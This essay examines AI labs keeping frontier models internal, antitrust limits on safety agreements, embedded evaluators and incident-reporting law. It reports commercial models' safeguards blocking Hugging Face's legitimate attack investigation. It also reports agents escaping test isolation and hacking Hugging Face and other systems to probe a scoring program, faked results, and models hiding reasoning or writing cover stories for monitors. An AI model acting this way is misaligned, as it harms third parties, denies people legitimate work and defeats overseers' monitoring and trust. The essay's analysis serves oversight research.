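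Companies that agree to limit competition can't easily defend themselves under US antitrust law by citing good intentions. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price because it feared that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court held that the society couldn't justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed with each other to delay releasing a model would have to make a fairly similar argument.

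European law also covers agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust fumes better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. Unlike the carmakers' agreement, which made their products worse for the public, an agreement to delay AI releases for safety might make the products better. European law exempts agreements that bring benefits consumers share and that the companies couldn't achieve with a less restrictive agreement. But the companies themselves would have to show that their agreement qualified, and they could face large fines if they were wrong.

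The law also makes verification harder. To confirm that a rival is waiting, a company would need to know when the rival plans to train and release its models, and competitors are not supposed to exchange that kind of information. An independent evaluator could check each company separately and report only whether it had kept its promise. Even a public offer to wait if rivals also wait carries some legal risk, because American regulators have treated invitations to collude as unlawful.

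Companies have safer options. Each can wait on its own, as Anthropic did in 2022 and again when it delayed training in 2026. They can tell one another about faults and agree on technical standards for testing, provided they don't use the standards to divide the market. The Defense Production Act lets the US government approve voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participating companies a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also write an antitrust exemption for safety agreements, with a time limit and outside supervision.

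Companies may also lobby together for a law that makes everyone wait. This is the simplest way out of the dilemma because a legal requirement doesn't depend on trust between rivals. Amodei and Hassabis now ask for roughly this. But a company can publicly call for rules while privately resisting them. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said on X that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. Such audits would let each company check whether its rivals were following the rules.

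## Keeping the strongest models for internal use

A company can keep its best model off the market and still use it privately without its rivals' agreement. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to do this with all their future frontier models. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. The sources said these models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

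### The options under discussion

*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) lists three options for the companies. They could reserve future frontier models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models.

Using the models only internally would keep them away from criminals and from competitors who learn from their answers, unless somebody stole the weights. It wouldn't change what the models could do inside the company. Narrow products would give customers some of the benefits in fields such as science and office work. They resemble the specialised tools Hassabis wanted, but the company would already have built the general model behind them. The company could limit how powerful its internal models become only by ending training, and even then staff could still use the models they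 had.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Neither company has announced a plan to stop public releases permanently.

The most alarming claims come only from people Mills doesn't name. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but the companies employ thousands of people, and some of the sources work elsewhere. Readers can't tell how many of the sources think the problem is fixable and how many want training to stop.

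On-the-record evidence supports some of the report. In August, Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic has paused general releases of new advanced models. There is good evidence that people at both companies are worried, but much less evidence about what most of them want to do.

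### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well several models could hack. On 8 July it started tests that launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 agents joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood Research employee who worked on the investigation, says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

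Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce answers, and that they broke in mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Hugging Face had thought they came to steal the answers. The agents had inferred that the program would check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

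The agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems but took little customer data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. They also read some records of search queries. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no tampering with its public models but had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

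OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes other targets besides Hugging Face. Agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how important this was. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).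 On 20 July, nine days after the break-in, OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own.

The model was more dangerous in this test than it would have been in a product. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the same test. OpenAI also has monitors that read models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

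A developer has to remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do, so testing will always carry some of this risk. But OpenAI could have left the monitors on, and it now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested on tasks that involve using tools.

Those monitors depend on models writing down what they are doing, which the agents in July mostly did. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts in the investigation contained faked results, but that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program. If newer models hide their reasoning, as Mills's sources say, the monitors will catch less.

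Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have reported models escaping from restricted environments during internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

### What a model can do before release

Companies have usually timed their safety tests around a model's release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this with crash-testing cars. Testing before sale makes sense for cars because the main danger is to the buyer, but an AI model can do harm while its developer is still training it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that nobody could have prevented the Hugging Face attack by testing a finished model, because the problem arose much earlier.

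Apollo Research had published the report by Stix and colleagues, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, more than a year before the attack. It concentrates on two dangers of internal deployment. A company could let a misaligned model help with AI research, where it might weaken the controls on itself or on later models. A company could also gain enormous power without outsiders noticing.

The first danger depends on how much work a company gives its models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2 "heavily" for coding, long independent tasks and generating data. If a developer trains its next model on such data, a fault in one model could pass to the next. A model that writes code for the company's monitoring software could also introduce a flaw into that software, deliberately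 or by accident.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that in early 2026 models at all four companies could start small "rogue deployments", running without permission for their own purposes, but were too bad at some of the necessary steps to do meaningful damage. The July attack is a reason to doubt that models remained this limited for long, although those agents were working on hacking tasks and had far more computing power than ordinary users get.

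The second danger that Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research describe is that a company can use these models to automate its scarcest resource, research talent, while "sheltered from external oversight and competitors' eyes". An internal-only policy could speed this up, because a company that kept selling its older models would still have revenue and could devote its newest model entirely to research instead of serving customers.

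Stix and colleagues recommend that companies extend their safety policies to internal use. Each company would set rules for which staff and systems may use a model, appoint people to oversee that use, share selected information with outsiders, and work with the government to plan for emergencies. These measures are modest compared with a halt to training, and they would be useful under any of the three options.

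### How far behind is the public?

Hassabis told Abram in April 2026 that the technology available to the public was perhaps three to six months behind what laboratories had. Outsiders can't measure this gap directly, because companies rarely disclose when a model first works. They can measure the time between first hearing about a model and being able to use it.

| Model | First public account | General access | Gap |
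|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | A safer version, Fable 5, in June | About 9 weeks |
| OpenAI's Astra | 1 August, through its proofs | Early September | About 5 weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | 14 August | No plan to release it | No end date |
| OpenAI's October mathematics model | 6 October at the latest | None by 24 November | At least 7 weeks |

These gaps are shorter than Hassabis's estimate, but they leave out the time each company spent using the model before telling anyone. Another month or two of private use would put the Mythos gap within his range. The dates are therefore compatible with his estimate, at least for models that companies eventually released.

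The gap in ability may be growing even if the gap in months isn't. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, as METR estimated, a three-month lead now represents about as much progress as a six-month lead did then.

Cybersecurity gives a rough idea of how much models can improve in one generation. Opus 4.6, the last model Anthropic had released before Mythos Preview, found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Anthropic told Axios that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands" of flaws. That is at least 20 times as many, although the second figure is an estimate rather than a count of flaws already found.

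Some unreleased models are less far ahead. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was a smaller step up than Mythos. Mills's sources describe models "far more powerful" than public ones but gave no figures. If the companies stop releasing new models and continue their research, the gap will grow by a month every month, and Hassabis's estimate will soon be out of date.

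### What outsiders lose as the gap grows

Defenders may end up with weaker tools than the AI that attacks them. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. OpenAI's agents had been working without most of these restrictions. Hugging Face said the episode wasn't an argument against safeguards, and advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers.

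A limited release can help some defenders. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. But Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that this lets AI companies help decide who gets the best defences. A small hospital's software supplier probably needs the help more than Apple does, but is much less likely to get access.

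Scientists can use the proofs and other results a company publishes, but they can't try a private model on their own problems or study where it fails. Safety researchers outside the companies lose even more. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, outsiders with only older models will also learn little about controlling the newest ones. Most of that research will then come from the companies that want to use the models.

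Regulators may not find out what they need to regulate. The public learned of the July attack because it had an outside victim that could detect it. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's research cluster, OpenAI could have decided for itself how much to disclose.

### Evaluators with a desk inside

Outside evaluators can examine an internal model only if the company gives them access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

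A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The agreements vary in length and scope. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models, including those it uses only internally, try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo may also tell the public about the limits of its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

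On 12 September Altman pledged to give evaluators employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and is glad that OpenAI is running the pilot voluntarily. He thinks it may satisfy the White House accord but doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. Evaluators who can examine only agreed subjects may miss problems that no one thought to include.

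METR's work on the July attack is an early example of what such access can achieve. Two METR staff and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. When they noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR stated at the start that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Such statements are valuable because they give readers some idea of how much important information they are missing.

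The investigation also had serious limits. It did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the company's response. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also admitted that it needs good relations with AI companies, and that fear of discouraging future invitations had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but an evaluator that the company was required to invite would have less reason for this fear.

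A permanent team might have recognised the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw separately in May, but it would also need someone to act on its advice. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. METR has proposed that companies systematically record incidents of agents misbehaving and have the most serious ones investigated further, according to The Decoder. Evaluators could use these records to look for patterns among incidents that seem minor on their own.

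### What the law requires before release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. The public can't see these summaries.

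Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July attack injured nobody, and lawyers could argue about whether it met the second test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

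New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report such incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A shorter deadline will help only after a company knows what happened. OpenAI admitted its role within a day of discovering it, but by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for about a week.

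Neither state defines what it means to use a model "extensively" inside a company. A model that writes much of the company's code should count, but a research model that runs only in tests, like the one behind the July attack, may not.

American hacking law might apply instead. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the attack to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. Prosecutors won a conviction against the worm's author, but he had released it on purpose. They would find it much harder to show that anyone at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face.

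Most of the duties for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act begin when a company offers the model in Europe. The Act's preamble suggests that some models used only inside a company may be exempt from those duties, but adds that the riskiest models should always be subject to them. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions.

The European Commission may soon have to interpret that exemption. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after both disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the exemption covers such tests. OpenAI had planned to run its July test in a closed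 environment, but the agents got into Hugging Face's live systems. The Commission would have to decide whether the developer's plan or the model's actions determine if a test counts as "real-world".
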